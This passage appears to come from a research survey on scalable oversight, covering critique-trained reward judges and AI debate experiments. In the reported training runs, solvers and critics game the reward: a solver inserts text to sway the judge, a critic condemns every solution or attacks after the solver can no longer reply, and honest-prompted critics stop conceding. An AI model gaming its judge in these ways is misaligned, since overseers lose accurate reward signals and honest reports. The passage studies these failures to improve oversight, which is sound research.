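Human critiques can provide a more independent check on a judge's reasons. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains why a judge needs this check more than a model solving maths problems does. A judge choosing between two answers can be right half the time by guessing, but a model is very unlikely to guess the answer to an open-ended maths problem, so a right answer in maths is much better evidence of sound reasoning.

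One study compared judges' critiques on HelpSteer3 with the human comments and found that even strong models often gave faulty reasons for right verdicts. The rate for Gemini 2.5 Pro was 26%, about twice the 12% that Lai and colleagues measured for the same model and dataset. The two groups compared reasons differently, so a fidelity score depends heavily on how strictly one checks for a match.

The researchers first looked for a reliable way to tell whether a critique was sound. On 49 examples they labelled themselves, GPT-5 mini was right 49% of the time when asked directly. It was right 86% of the time when it extracted the main points from the human critique and the judge's critique and measured how well they overlapped.

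The most accurate method used Gemini 2.5 Pro to measure recall, the share of the human critic's points that the judge also mentions. It was right on 46 of the 49 examples. But Wang and colleagues warn that recall tends to cause reward hacking in training. This is probably because a judge can raise its recall by listing every fault it can think of. Wang and colleagues chose F1 instead, which also counts the share of the judge's points that appear in the human critique, so irrelevant complaints lower the score.

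The judge's training reward is then

- 0 for a wrong verdict,
- 1 for a right verdict with poor overlap, and
- 1 + λ for a right verdict with an F1 above 0.5,

where λ sets how much the reasons count. There is also a penalty for badly formatted output. With two base models of seven and eight billion parameters, judges trained this way overtook judges trained on verdicts alone after about 70 steps and stayed ahead on held-out HelpSteer3 examples.

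Human critiques are expensive, so the researchers also trained a separate model to predict this reward for examples that have only a preferred answer. They keep updating it while the judge trains, because it would become less reliable as the judge's critiques change. The same problem occurs when a reward model scores a policy that is changing, but here it occurs in training the judge.

### Training on revised answers

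A developer can also run a critic once, store the revised answers and fine-tune the answering model on them. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Constitutional AI* (2022). A model answered harmful requests, criticised its own answers using written principles, and rewrote them. The researchers then fine-tuned a model on the rewritten answers, so that it could answer in the same way without first criticising and rewriting. In a later stage, they used reinforcement learning based on a model's preferences between answers.

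More recent work also uses critiques and revisions to train the critic or the reviser. In *CriticGen*, Du, Zuo and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 write criteria for each answer. GPT-5 then gave a score, a reason, a specific suggestion and a rewritten answer for each criterion. They kept an example only if Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the same score, which left about 1.2 million examples for training and testing.

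A model fine-tuned on this data revised a set of answers, and GPT-5 rated 73% of the revisions as better than the originals and about 7% as worse. Since GPT-5 also wrote the training examples, the model may partly have learned to make changes that GPT-5 rates highly. The experiment trains a model to improve existing answers, so it doesn't show whether training on the revised answers would help a model write better ones from the start.

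The ability to filter is an advantage of using critiques to make training data. At test time, every user needs an answer, including those whose questions the critic handles badly. A developer making training data can discard every doubtful case and keep only revisions that pass a test or that several models agree on. A critic too unreliable to use on every question could still produce good data for some.

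Without such a filter, a model would learn from the critic's mistakes too. If a model perfectly imitated the programs revised after CTRL's supervised stage, it would pass 8.36% of those problems, the same as with revision at test time, and it would fail some problems it used to solve. On new problems, it could do better or worse, depending on whether it learned a general method or just copied particular changes. The trained model also has to produce in one attempt what previously took an answer, a critique and a revision.

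None of the recent experiments described here compares test-time revision with training the answering model on the same revised answers. The closest earlier work is *Enhancing LLM Reasoning via Critique Models with Test-Time and Training-Time Supervision* (2024), by some of the same researchers as *Critique-RL*. It used critics to guide revisions at test time and to help the answering model produce solutions for its own further training. A matched comparison would save the revisions guided by one critic, train the answering model on them, and compare the trained model on new questions with the original model helped by that critic.

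## Debate as a help to the judge

A critic working alone can invent a fault, and nobody has a reason to challenge it. Debate gives each side an opponent with a reason to challenge its claims. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate as a way to train models. Most experiments since have used fixed models and tested whether reading a debate helps a judge reach the right verdict.

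### The original proposal

In the proposed game, two copies of a model each answer a question and then take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the winner. Reinforcement learning makes both copies better at winning. After training, the model can answer questions without a debate.

The proposal rests on the claim that refuting a lie is easier than telling one. Irving and colleagues illustrate this by counting prime numbers, and the same method works for the earlier question about how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 2 or by 3. A debater who answers 83 must also say how many are between 1 and 50 and how many are between 51 and 100. The true counts are 33 and 34, so if the debater's two counts add up to 83, at least one is wrong. The opponent picks a wrong one, the debater splits that range in half, and they repeat this until only one number remains, which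 takes at most seven splits. The judge can then check that number.

In the paper's one experiment, a small image classifier acted as the judge and saw six pixels of a handwritten digit. With randomly chosen pixels, it identified 59.4% of the digits. When an honest debater and a lying one took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won on 88.9% of the images. A search algorithm chose the pixels for both sides, so the experiment didn't train any debaters, and the judge didn't change either. The next section covers later experiments that did train language models to debate, such as those in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024).

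### Stories the judge hasn't read

A fair test of debate needs a comparison in which the judge hears only one side. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi et al., 2023) introduced such a comparison, called consultancy. A single expert argues for an assigned answer, which is right half the time, and the judge asks questions before deciding. The paper presents consultancy as a worst case of training on human feedback, where a model learns to sound right to people who can't check its claims.

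In one study, human debaters, many of them from New York University's debate team, argued about short stories that the judges hadn't read. Judges were right 84% of the time with debate and 74% with consultancy. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, the two methods did equally well.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got better results with AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. They used the same kind of questions, each with two possible answers.

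| Help for the judge | AI judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

The debaters could quote the story, and a program marked which quotes were genuine. AI judges did even better when they saw the quotes without the arguments. Much of the benefit therefore came from evidence that the judge couldn't otherwise see. The benefit disappeared when the judge had the same information as the debaters. GPT-4 judging debates between copies of itself did worse than GPT-4 answering alone on nine of ten benchmarks, and a weaker judge, Claude 2, gained nothing from debates between GPT-4 models.

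*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to nine tasks, including maths, logic and questions about images. Debate beat consultancy across the tasks. When the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't read, every judge except the weakest also did better with debate than alone. On text questions without a hidden article, debate slightly helped one of the four judges, made no clear difference to another, and made the weakest and strongest judges worse.

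Debate easily outperforms consultancy when half the consultants have to argue for a wrong answer, so Kenton and colleagues also studied consultants that argued for the answer they would have chosen themselves. Judges were then about as likely to believe a mistaken consultant as a correct one, so using their verdicts as a reward could reinforce the consultant's mistakes. When an opponent argued the other side, judges caught many more of the mistakes but also rejected somewhat more correct answers.

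They stress that they were interested in training but tested only inference, as a proxy. In theory, debate guarantees accurate verdicts only when the debaters have been trained to convergence, and theirs had not been.

### A critic that is free to agree

Elasky and colleagues returned to the harder setting, where the judge can see everything the debaters see. A proposer writes a solution and argues for it, a critic says whether it agrees and why, and the judge decides whether the solution is correct. In the comparison condition, the proposer argues without a critic. Neither condition forces a model to defend an answer it would reject.

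The experiments used five pairings of a stronger debater with a weaker judge. Three pairings worked on 976 programming problems and two on 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver works out a rule from a few coloured grids and applies it to a new one. The last two columns show how often the judge did its own checking when it reached a correct verdict.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate, in points of macro-F1 | Judge checks, proposer alone | Judge checks, debate |
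|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The first gain fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt for the judge, which Elasky and colleagues consider the safer estimate. The last two gains are too small to distinguish from zero.

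Macro-F1 is a way of scoring verdicts that gives no credit for always saying yes. For each kind of solution, right or wrong, one calculates

F1 = 2 × hits ÷ (2 × hits + false alarms + misses).

For right solutions, a hit means accepting one, a false alarm means accepting a wrong one, and a miss means rejecting a right one. For wrong solutions, a hit means rejecting one, and the other two swap places. Macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 scores. These are the approximate figures for the first pairing, per 100 programs:

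| | Proposer alone | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Right programs accepted | 70.2 | 70.3 |
| Right programs rejected | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| Wrong programs accepted | 16.0 | 8.7 |
| Wrong programs rejected | 10.3 | 17.6 |
| Accuracy | 80.5% | 87.9% |
| Macro-F1 | 0.70 | 0.83 |

A judge that accepted every program would have 74% accuracy but a macro-F1 of only 0.42. Readers who mistake gains in macro-F1 for gains in accuracy will also overestimate them, since 14 points of macro-F1 here correspond to about 7 points of accuracy.

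### Fewer wrong answers accepted

Nearly all of the improvement in that pairing came from the judge accepting fewer wrong programs. It accepted about 61% of them when the proposer argued alone and 33% after a debate. By the same calculation, the rate fell from 49% to 22% for the Gemini pairing and from 70% to 47% for the Claude pairing.

Elasky and colleagues argue that, for a reward, accepting wrong answers is a more important error than rejecting right ones. Accepting a wrong answer teaches the policy that flawed reasoning earns reward, they say, while rejecting a right one only withholds reward. False rejections do more harm than this suggests, because algorithms that subtract a group average also make the rejected answers less likely. But in Egashira and colleagues' training runs, wrongly accepting answers did more damage than wrongly rejecting them, which fits the general point.

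Rad and colleagues' measure, the acceptance rate for right answers minus the rate for wrong ones, gives a rough idea of how much the change could help. For the first pairing, it rises from about 34 percentage points to 62, so training on the debate labels should be considerably faster, at least until the policy learns which errors the judge accepts.

The count of false acceptances is accurate only if the benchmark correctly identifies which programs fail. In earlier experiments on another programming benchmark, BigCodeBench, Elasky and colleagues found that judges accepted 90% of failing programs after a debate, compared with 30% when they saw only the program. They traced the increase to faulty tests and ambiguous instructions. A later review found at least one flaw in 57% of the benchmark's 1,140 tasks, so some of the programs counted as wrong were probably fine.

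### When a critic helps

Debate helped in the three pairings where the critic classified solutions better than the judge did when the judge saw only the solution. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge or barely better. The debater was better at checking solutions than at writing them in all five pairings, so that advantage alone wasn't enough for debate to help.

The judge also had to check what the critic told it. One programming task from the first pairing was to build a tree whose subtree sizes add up to a requested total. For a tree with n nodes, the smallest possible total is 2n − 1, but the program ruled out only totals below n. After the critic pointed this out, the judge tried three nodes and a total of 3, worked out that the resulting tree would total 5, and rejected the program.

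The gpt-oss judge handled a similar objection badly. A program printed 4 for an input of 0, when the right answer was 1, and the critic identified that input. The judge wrote a table that wrongly showed the program treating 0 as a special case, and accepted the program with 99% confidence.

Claude Opus, not a human, reviewed the transcripts to measure how often judges checked. It may have misjudged some of them, but the fall from 82% to 31% is too large for small errors to explain.

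A better judge gains less from debate. When Elasky and colleagues replaced the judge in the first pairing with the 122-billion-parameter model, the judge's macro-F1 without a critic rose from 0.69 to 0.81. With debate it stayed at about 0.84, so the gain from debate shrank from 14 points to 3.3. Simplifying the original judge's prompt had a similar effect. In both cases, the score with debate stayed near the critic's own while the judge's score without a critic rose, so the gain depends heavily on how poorly the judge does alone.

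Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that the rule about when debate helps is still a hypothesis, since it rests on only five pairings. The critic's advantage and the judge's checking were both present in three pairings and both absent in two, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The three successful pairings also used the most capable models, and general ability might explain both. For the two unsuccessful pairings, the data rule out gains of more than about three to five points, but not smaller ones.

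Rebuttals did not help the judge in any pairing. In the three successful pairings, the judge did as well after reading only the critic's opening statement as after a full debate, and gave the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time. Kenton and colleagues likewise found that three rounds of debate were no better than one. One independent critique seems to be enough for labelling answers at test time, and it takes less compute. A second proposer arguing for its own solution was less useful than a critic. It made no clear difference in the first pairing and made the smallest judge worse.

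### People and AI models as judges

Irving and colleagues worried that no argument would change the mind of a judge who already believed something false. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 507 people and eight AI models. The questions covered little-known developments in science and technology, and about half the people started with a false belief about the topic. Each judge chose between two statements, read a debate between copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

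| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after it |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The changes for Gemini and Claude could be due to chance. Consultancy didn't help people, whose accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

The title overstates the contrast. People improved more, but they started below chance and still finished far behind most of the AI judges. Carro and colleagues suggest that the AI judges had little to gain because they had already learned most of the facts in training. When the researchers instructed AI judges to start from a true or false belief, debate did help two of them, raising Gemini 2.5 Pro from 50.3% to 60.1% and GPT-4o from 53.8% to 60.9%. Developers still have good reason to test the particular judge that will supply the reward,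 because the same debates improved one model's verdicts and made another's much worse.

A developer collecting labels from people can also discard those given with low confidence. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, dropping verdicts with less than 75% confidence left 65% of the questions and raised accuracy to 94%. A similar cut-off raised accuracy from 61% to 74% in Carro and colleagues' data. Khan and colleagues found their AI judges overconfident, so discarding low-confidence labels would probably work less well with AI judges.

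### From better verdicts to training

A developer can predict fairly well what the first training set would contain from the judge's verdicts on a fixed model's answers. If the developer fine-tuned the proposer in the first pairing on the programs that the judge accepts, about 19% of those programs would be wrong without a critic, compared with about 11% with one.

The prediction gets worse after the first round of filtering. If the model learned to write programs in the same proportions as the accepted ones, it would be right 89% of the time instead of 74%, but its remaining mistakes would all be ones that got past the critic and judge. If they gave the same verdicts again, they would accept every wrong program instead of 33% of them, and a second round of filtering would remove nothing. In practice, the change would be less extreme because verdicts vary and new problems bring new mistakes.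 Even so, the 33% rate applies only to the starting model's programs.

Training through debate would change the debaters too. A proposer rewarded for winning could learn to hide its errors from the critic. A critic with the same incentive could become better at finding real bugs or at inventing convincing ones. Even without such training, the critics in the programming experiments wrongly rejected 3% to 11% of all programs, mostly because they traced the code incorrectly and reported faults that didn't exist.

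For the same reason, a disappointing test-time result doesn't reliably predict how well debate would work as a training signal. These models had no training in debate, and Kenton and colleagues suggest that trained debaters might learn to use later rounds to attack their opponents' earlier arguments. Rebuttals could then help judges, though they made no difference here.

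## Debate as a training game

Irving and colleagues proposed training debaters in 2018. Another researcher tried this in 2023 and found no significant gain in judge accuracy. The first language-model experiment to show a benefit came in 2024 with *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, in which Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model to argue about short stories that the judge hadn't read.

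### Debaters trained to win

Each debater defended an assigned answer in two speeches. At each turn, the researchers sampled two versions of the speech, played the debate to its end from both, and scored each version by the judge's final confidence in that debater's side. They then used a modified form of DPO to train the model towards the higher-scoring speech. The judge was GPT-4 Turbo, which they first fine-tuned on human verdicts because the standard version agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time.

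Training raised the debater's win rate against other versions of itself from 31% to 67%. The judge's accuracy rose by four percentage points, although the training didn't reward debaters for being right. Consultants trained in the same way persuaded the judge about 50% of the time, up from 36%, but the judge became no more accurate.

After DPO, the debater quoted nearly twice as many words from the story as before, while the consultant quoted fewer and repeated itself more. Arnesen and colleagues also tested both with an untrained GPT-4o judge. The debaters that had won most often with the first judge also won most often with GPT-4o (a correlation of 0.98), but for consultants the correlation was only 0.51. Much of what the consultants had learned apparently worked only on the first judge.

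Rebuttal added little to the judge's accuracy, which was 77% with debates and 75% with speeches by two consultants who had never seen each other's arguments.

The four-point gain in verdict accuracy is encouraging, but the experiment couldn't show whether training would lead a model to choose right answers more often, because the debaters had to argue for whichever answer they were assigned.

### A critic in the training loop

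Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured this in a 2026 experiment. (Their 2024 study, discussed in the previous section, used only fixed models.) They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on maths problems similar to those in AIME. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a weaker model whose weights stayed frozen. On its own, the judge solved about two thirds of the problems. The trained model started slightly below that level and soon overtook the judge.

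In each round, a solver writes a solution, a critic attacks it, and the judge decides whether the final answer is right. The same policy plays both solver and critic under different prompts, and each can reason privately before writing anything the other sees. The judge votes eight times. If the share of votes for the solver is r, the rewards are

solver: r

critic: 1 − r.

Six votes out of eight thus give the solver 0.75 and the critic 0.25, minus any penalties for bad formatting or excess length.

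Kenton and colleagues compared this with RLVR and with training on the judge's votes without a critic. Of the three methods, only RLVR trained on the answer key.

They tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for verdicts unrelated to the truth. If the judge accepts a share a of right solutions and a share b of wrong ones, then

MCC = (a − b) × √[p(1 − p) ÷ q(1 − q)],

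where p is the share of solutions that are right and q the share that the judge accepts. The first factor is Rad and colleagues' measure of a faulty checker.

| Training signal | Peak accuracy on new problems | Accuracy after the peak | Judge's MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Fell | Fell steadily |
| Judge with a trained critic | 74.7% | Held | Stable for much longer |
| Answer key (RLVR) | 77.3% | Levelled off | – |

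Debate recovered about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the answer key. The ranking of the first two peaks is probably right, but Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate of 99.9% certainty is too high, because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

### The value of a steady judge

Adding a second player raises peak accuracy by a modest two percentage points, but comparing peaks makes training with the judge alone look better than it would be in practice. The researchers used the answer key to find the judge-only peak. A developer who had the key would train on it directly, and one without it couldn't tell when accuracy started to fall. If the run stopped late, accuracy with the judge alone would already have dropped below its peak, whereas with debate the stopping point hardly matters.

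The decline without a critic occurred because the solver learned to add text meant to sway the judge. This text appeared in about 90% of its solutions within the first third of training. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. In debate, the solver still sometimes skipped steps but didn't develop the same tricks.

Such tricks spread easily because they work on every problem. With RLVR, the reward was much higher on the training problems than on new ones, but when the judge supplied the reward, it was similar on both. Cutting the training set to a fifth of its size widened the gap far more for RLVR than for the judge. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge's weaknesses are similar across questions, while mathematical skill is more specific. Errors shared across questions were also the harmful ones in majority-vote training.

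Slower training may explain some of the steadiness, though. To keep the two players stable, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter, and only about half of each batch trained the solver, so any reward hacking would have taken more steps to appear. Matches between earlier and later versions of the players suggest that slower training isn't the whole explanation. The solver stopped improving about 40% of the way through and the critic somewhat earlier, and accuracy then held steady instead of falling. A run without a critic at the lower learning rate would show how much the critic contributes.

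### Where training departed from test time

Several of the findings would have surprised someone who knew only the test-time results.

**Rebuttals helped in training when the judge was weak.** Elasky and colleagues reported in *When does debate help a weak judge?* that rebuttals made no difference to verdicts in their tests, but cautioned that they might still be useful in training. Kenton and colleagues found no benefit from rebuttals with their standard judge. They then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its answer to fewer than 50 words. The weakened judge's MCC held up best when the solver could reply to the critic, less well with a critique alone, and worst with no critic. The solver's accuracy followed the same order. The solver trained by the weakened judge with a rebuttal was nearly as accurate as the one trained by the standard judge with a critique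 alone.

The weakened judge's verdicts were worse from the start, but with a rebuttal they declined no faster than the standard judge's did with a critique. Kenton and colleagues therefore suspect that the rate of decline matters more than the starting level. A test on a fixed model measures only the starting level.

Elasky and colleagues found that, at test time, an untrained critic cut the share of wrong programs that one judge accepted by nearly half. But in Kenton and colleagues' preliminary training runs, frozen critics did no better than having no critic, and sometimes worse. This makes sense if a frozen critic and a frozen judge are seen as a single fixed scorer, because the solver can learn which mistakes get past the pair, just as it learns which get past the judge. A critic that trains alongside the solver can look for the new mistakes. However, optimising the critic brought little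 benefit in an imitation of debate training based on best-of-n, which the next section describes.

When the judge saw two solutions and had to pick the better one, the policy hacked the reward faster than it hacked the ordinary one, even though a right solution might expose a wrong one. Part of the reason may be that most comparisons don't pair a right solution with a wrong one. If a model is right 75% of the time, at least 62.5% of random pairs contain two right solutions or two wrong ones. The judge still has to pick a winner in these pairs, so the reward depends on something other than whether the answer is right.

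In another experiment, the researchers froze the solver and trained the critic with the answer key. The critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well when rewarded for doing so correctly, but it made slow progress when rewarded for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict. It could evidently tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, but the judge's verdicts changed either too rarely or too unpredictably for the critic to learn how to convey this.

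### Holding the critic back

Debate did not work without a limit on the length of critiques. In early runs with no limit, critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured longer arguments. According to Kenton and colleagues' account of the project, the solver's accuracy then collapsed. Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words prevented this, and the main results pool runs with all three. The limits also prevent the critic from explaining a subtle error at length, which may be one reason debate performed worse than the answer key as a training signal.

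The critic has an advantage because it sees the solution before writing its critique. The solver must write a solution that can withstand an objection it can't foresee.

Even within the limits, the critics weren't reliably honest. One critic was prompted to confirm correct solutions and raise only faults that mattered. It often conceded early in training but hardly ever did by the end, when it behaved no differently from a critic prompted to argue against every solution. Against the weakened judge, many of its objections were false. The reward also overrode the solver's instructions. When told to give wrong answers, the solver started with low accuracy, but training raised its accuracy to about the usual peak. Kenton and colleagues regard this as a mild test, since a prompt is much easier to override than a goal acquired in training.

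They don't object in principle to the critic being dishonest. After training, they keep only the solver's first answer and discard the rest of the debate, so the critic matters only through its effect on the solver. This is reasonable if the critic and solver are separate models. Here the two share weights, and nobody has tested whether a model that learns to make false objections as a critic becomes less honest in other tasks.

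Another way to restrain the critic is to have an outside checker test its objections. *RLAC* (2025) trains a model to write biographies while a critic names one claim that is probably false. The checker looks the claim up in Wikipedia. If the claim is false, the critic gets 1 and the writer 0, and otherwise the scores are reversed. The critic can't gain from rhetoric because its score doesn't depend on persuading anyone.

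The method raised the share of correct facts in eight-sentence biographies written by an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model from 65.3% to 88.9%. Checking every fact gave 86.7% and needed nearly six times as many checks, while training on reward model scores gave only 72.3%. As in Kenton and colleagues' runs, a trained critic did better than a frozen one. The method needs tasks in which individual claims can be checked reliably, whereas debate is meant to help when no such check is available.

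Carro and colleagues propose a third approach, using several judges. A panel should be harder to exploit if its members have different weaknesses, but they may share the same ones. Choudhury found that process reward models trained on different parts of the data all gave high scores to the same exploits.

Kenton and colleagues list further drawbacks. Debate takes more training steps to reach its peak, it complicates the software, and giving the critic its own weights would double the memory needed. The evidence also comes only from competition maths with a checkable final answer. This makes the judge's job harder in one way, because a judge who finds a gap in the reasoning still has to decide whether the final answer is right, which may mean solving the problem. In other ways maths is easier to judge, because a calculation could settle a dispute between two persuasive arguments, which isn't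 possible for questions of taste or policy.

### A better solver and a worse judge

In experiments Wells and colleagues ran at about the same time, the critic did learn to exploit the judge, but the solver kept improving. The debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct working on the harder problems in MATH. In one set of runs, where the judge was the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B, the critic learned to condemn every solution in strong language, whether or not it was right. In a four-turn version, it sometimes agreed with the solution at first and then attacked it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply. After about 50 steps the judge's verdicts became much less accurate, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions.

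The next table uses invented figures to illustrate how a solver can learn from such a judge when 75% of the solver's solutions are right. The first column describes a judge at the start of training, the second a judge that the critic has learned to exploit, and the third a judge that the solver has learned to exploit.

| | Start of training | Exploited by the critic | Exploited by the solver |
|---|---|---|---|
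| Right solutions accepted | 90% | 30% | 98% |
| Wrong solutions accepted | 40% | 5% | 97% |
| Verdicts that are correct | 82.5% | 46% | 74% |
| Average reward for right minus wrong | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| MCC | 0.52 | 0.25 | 0.03 |

A judge exploited by the critic is wrong more than half the time, but a right solution still earns 0.25 more reward on average than a wrong one. Policy-gradient training subtracts the average reward, so the solver keeps learning even though nearly all the rewards are low, at roughly half the original speed. A judge exploited by the solver gets 74% of its verdicts right by accepting nearly everything, so the solver learns almost nothing from it about being correct.

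Verdict accuracy would therefore rank these two judges in the wrong order as training signals, but the MCC ranks them correctly here. The direction of the errors also matters, and a critic pushes them in the less harmful direction. But if the critic wins every time, the solver gets the same reward for every solution. This may have happened in Kenton and colleagues' runs without a word limit.

The two experiments differ in almost every respect.

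| | Kenton and colleagues | Wells and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | Hard enough to leave room for improvement | Mostly solvable by the starting model |
| Private reasoning | Full length | Cut to 768 tokens |
| Critique | 50 to 150 words | Up to 768 tokens |
| Judge | Somewhat weaker than the trained policy | Much weaker, or as strong as the debaters |
| Judge during training | Held steady | Rejected more right solutions |
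| Solver's accuracy | Rose, then held | Rose |

Kenton and colleagues put most weight on the first two rows. The Qwen model could already solve most of the MATH problems, so Wells and colleagues had to shorten its reasoning to leave room for improvement through training. Some of the solver's gain might then come from learning to fit its reasoning into less space, which it could learn even from a crude training signal.

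Critique length seems at least as likely to explain the judge's decline. Kenton and colleagues' critics also overwhelmed the judge when their critiques had no length limit. A stronger judge helps but may not be enough. When Wells and colleagues used the Qwen model itself as the judge, it too rejected more correct solutions as training went on, though the change was slower and smaller. With that judge, debate was no better than training without a critic, probably because the judge could already classify nearly every solution correctly. Wells and colleagues report only one random seed, and no experiment has varied these conditions one at a time.

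### Guarantees that assume perfect players

In theory, debate works because honesty is the best strategy for perfect players, but reinforcement learning first has to find that strategy. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues point out that earlier theory left this step out. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) describes debaters who have to learn what the judge will accept, one verdict at a time, without ever seeing a correct answer.

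Lechner and colleagues prove that in some cases two debaters never learn to give right answers when they compete, but would learn after a fixed number of mistakes if they cooperated. Competing debaters may spend their turns on arguments that help them win but reveal little about the judge. Cooperation isn't an obvious remedy in practice, because Kenton and colleagues' critic learned slowly when rewarded for leading the judge to the truth.

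A second proof shows that wrong verdicts in debate can cause more mistakes than wrong labels do in ordinary online learning. In ordinary online learning, the learner normally sees the correct label after each prediction, and k wrong labels add roughly k mistakes in the long run. In debate, there are problems that a learner would master after d mistakes with a perfect judge, but k wrong verdicts cause a number of mistakes proportional to d × k. If d is 10, a judge that errs on 1% of questions could leave the learner wrong on something like 10% of them. These are worst cases and don't predict how a typical training run will go, but they show that a nearly perfect judge doesn't guarantee a nearly perfect model.

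Theorists have also had to deal with obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater splits a false claim into many smaller ones and hides the error in one of them, where even an honest expert can't find it. In prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed in 2025, one model (the prover) splits a claim into parts and the other (the estimator) gives a probability that each part is true. The prover then picks the part whose probability it thinks is most mistaken, and the process repeats on that part until the claims are simple enough to check. The estimator only has to give probabilities that the prover can't gain by disputing, which doesn't require finding the hidden error.

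Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train this protocol with Llama models of one, three and eight billion parameters, using multiple-choice questions about long texts. They trained the estimator at every iteration to predict a stronger model's verdicts on the final claims. They trained the prover with reinforcement learning at every fifth iteration, rewarding it for exposing the estimator's errors and for reaching correct answers.

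Neither the estimator nor the prover clearly learned anything. With the smallest models, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's reward was mostly negative. In a sample debate from the three-billion-parameter model, the smaller claims had little to do with the original one, and the estimator gave nearly all of them a probability close to 50%.

Guan and Hou conclude that the protocol's incentives are structurally mismatched with what gradient-based training can learn, but their data support a weaker claim. The prover's KL divergence from the starting model stayed almost flat, which means the prover hardly changed, so its behavior can't show where the incentives lead. It was updated every fifth iteration, or only 20 times in 100 iterations. The models were also too weak to split a claim sensibly, and the debates were too short for an obfuscated argument to arise. The experiment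 does show that this protocol requires more of its players than a single critique does. Kenton and colleagues' critic could start by pointing out a skipped step, whereas a prover gets no useful reward until it can break down a claim coherently.

Simpler rules might help with training. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* presents a protocol that handles the same class of problems as prover-estimator debate but is easier to run. Its guarantee is also stronger, since each player's best strategy no longer depends on how the other plays. That should make learning easier when the opponent is still changing, though the guarantee doesn't cover how long learning takes.

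### Frozen and retrained judges

A more recent successor to Irving and colleagues' pixel experiment helps explain what a critic contributes. Each image is divided into 36 squares, and the judge, again a small image classifier, sees four of them. A consultant names the digit or object and chooses all four squares. In debate, an opponent chooses two of the four and tries to lower the judge's confidence in the named answer. The outcome that matters is how often the named answer is right, because that answer is what a trained model would deliver.

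A search finds the players' best moves, so they have no weights to train. To imitate weaker and stronger optimisation, the researchers used quantilizers, which choose at random among the best-scoring fraction of the options. A quantilizer that chooses from the top tenth can't make any option more than ten times as likely as random choice would, the same kind of limit that best-of-10 has.

With a judge trained on random squares and then frozen, stronger optimisation made the consultant less accurate on all six sets of images. Its accuracy fell by 3.1 to 22.8 percentage points between random choice and full optimisation. Adding an opponent largely prevented this loss, and the debater's accuracy ended between 4.0 points below its starting level and 1.8 above. But even at its best setting, debate was less than three points more accurate than the answer the judge favoured on average over random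 squares.

The researchers then retrained the judge continually on the squares the players chose, and debate's advantage disappeared. On handwritten digits, the consultant named the right answer 94.4% of the time, and three two-turn versions of debate reached between 93.4% and 94.1%. Four-turn versions did worse, at 88% to 89%, and the reason is unknown.

This fits Kenton and colleagues' runs, where debate mostly protected a frozen judge from a solver that was learning to exploit it. In the image experiment, retraining the judge gave the same protection. But that retraining used the true label of every image, and a developer who had true labels for every question could use them to train the solver. When labels are too scarce to retrain the judge, a trained opponent may still be the more practical defence. The image experiment also involved no arguments, so it can't show whether a judge of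 limited ability benefits when an opponent explains an error to it.

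## Testing a training signal before training

A developer choosing between oversight methods would like to predict which one will train the best model without doing a training run with each. Wells and colleagues, who ran some of the debate training described in the previous section, sort experiments that don't change the model's weights into three kinds: measuring the starting model, reweighting a large pool of its samples, and optimising its prompt or context.

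### What each kind of experiment can show

Measurements on the starting model include how often a judge is right, how widely the scores vary, and whether right answers score higher on average. These measurements describe the conditions for the first few updates. Elasky and colleagues propose two measurements for debate: whether the critic classifies solutions better than the judge does, and whether the judge checks the critic's claims. They recommend these as an audit before deployment and make no claim about training. Measurements can help predict more of training when combined with a theory of how it proceeds, as in the simulations Hwang and colleagues built on their lock-in law.

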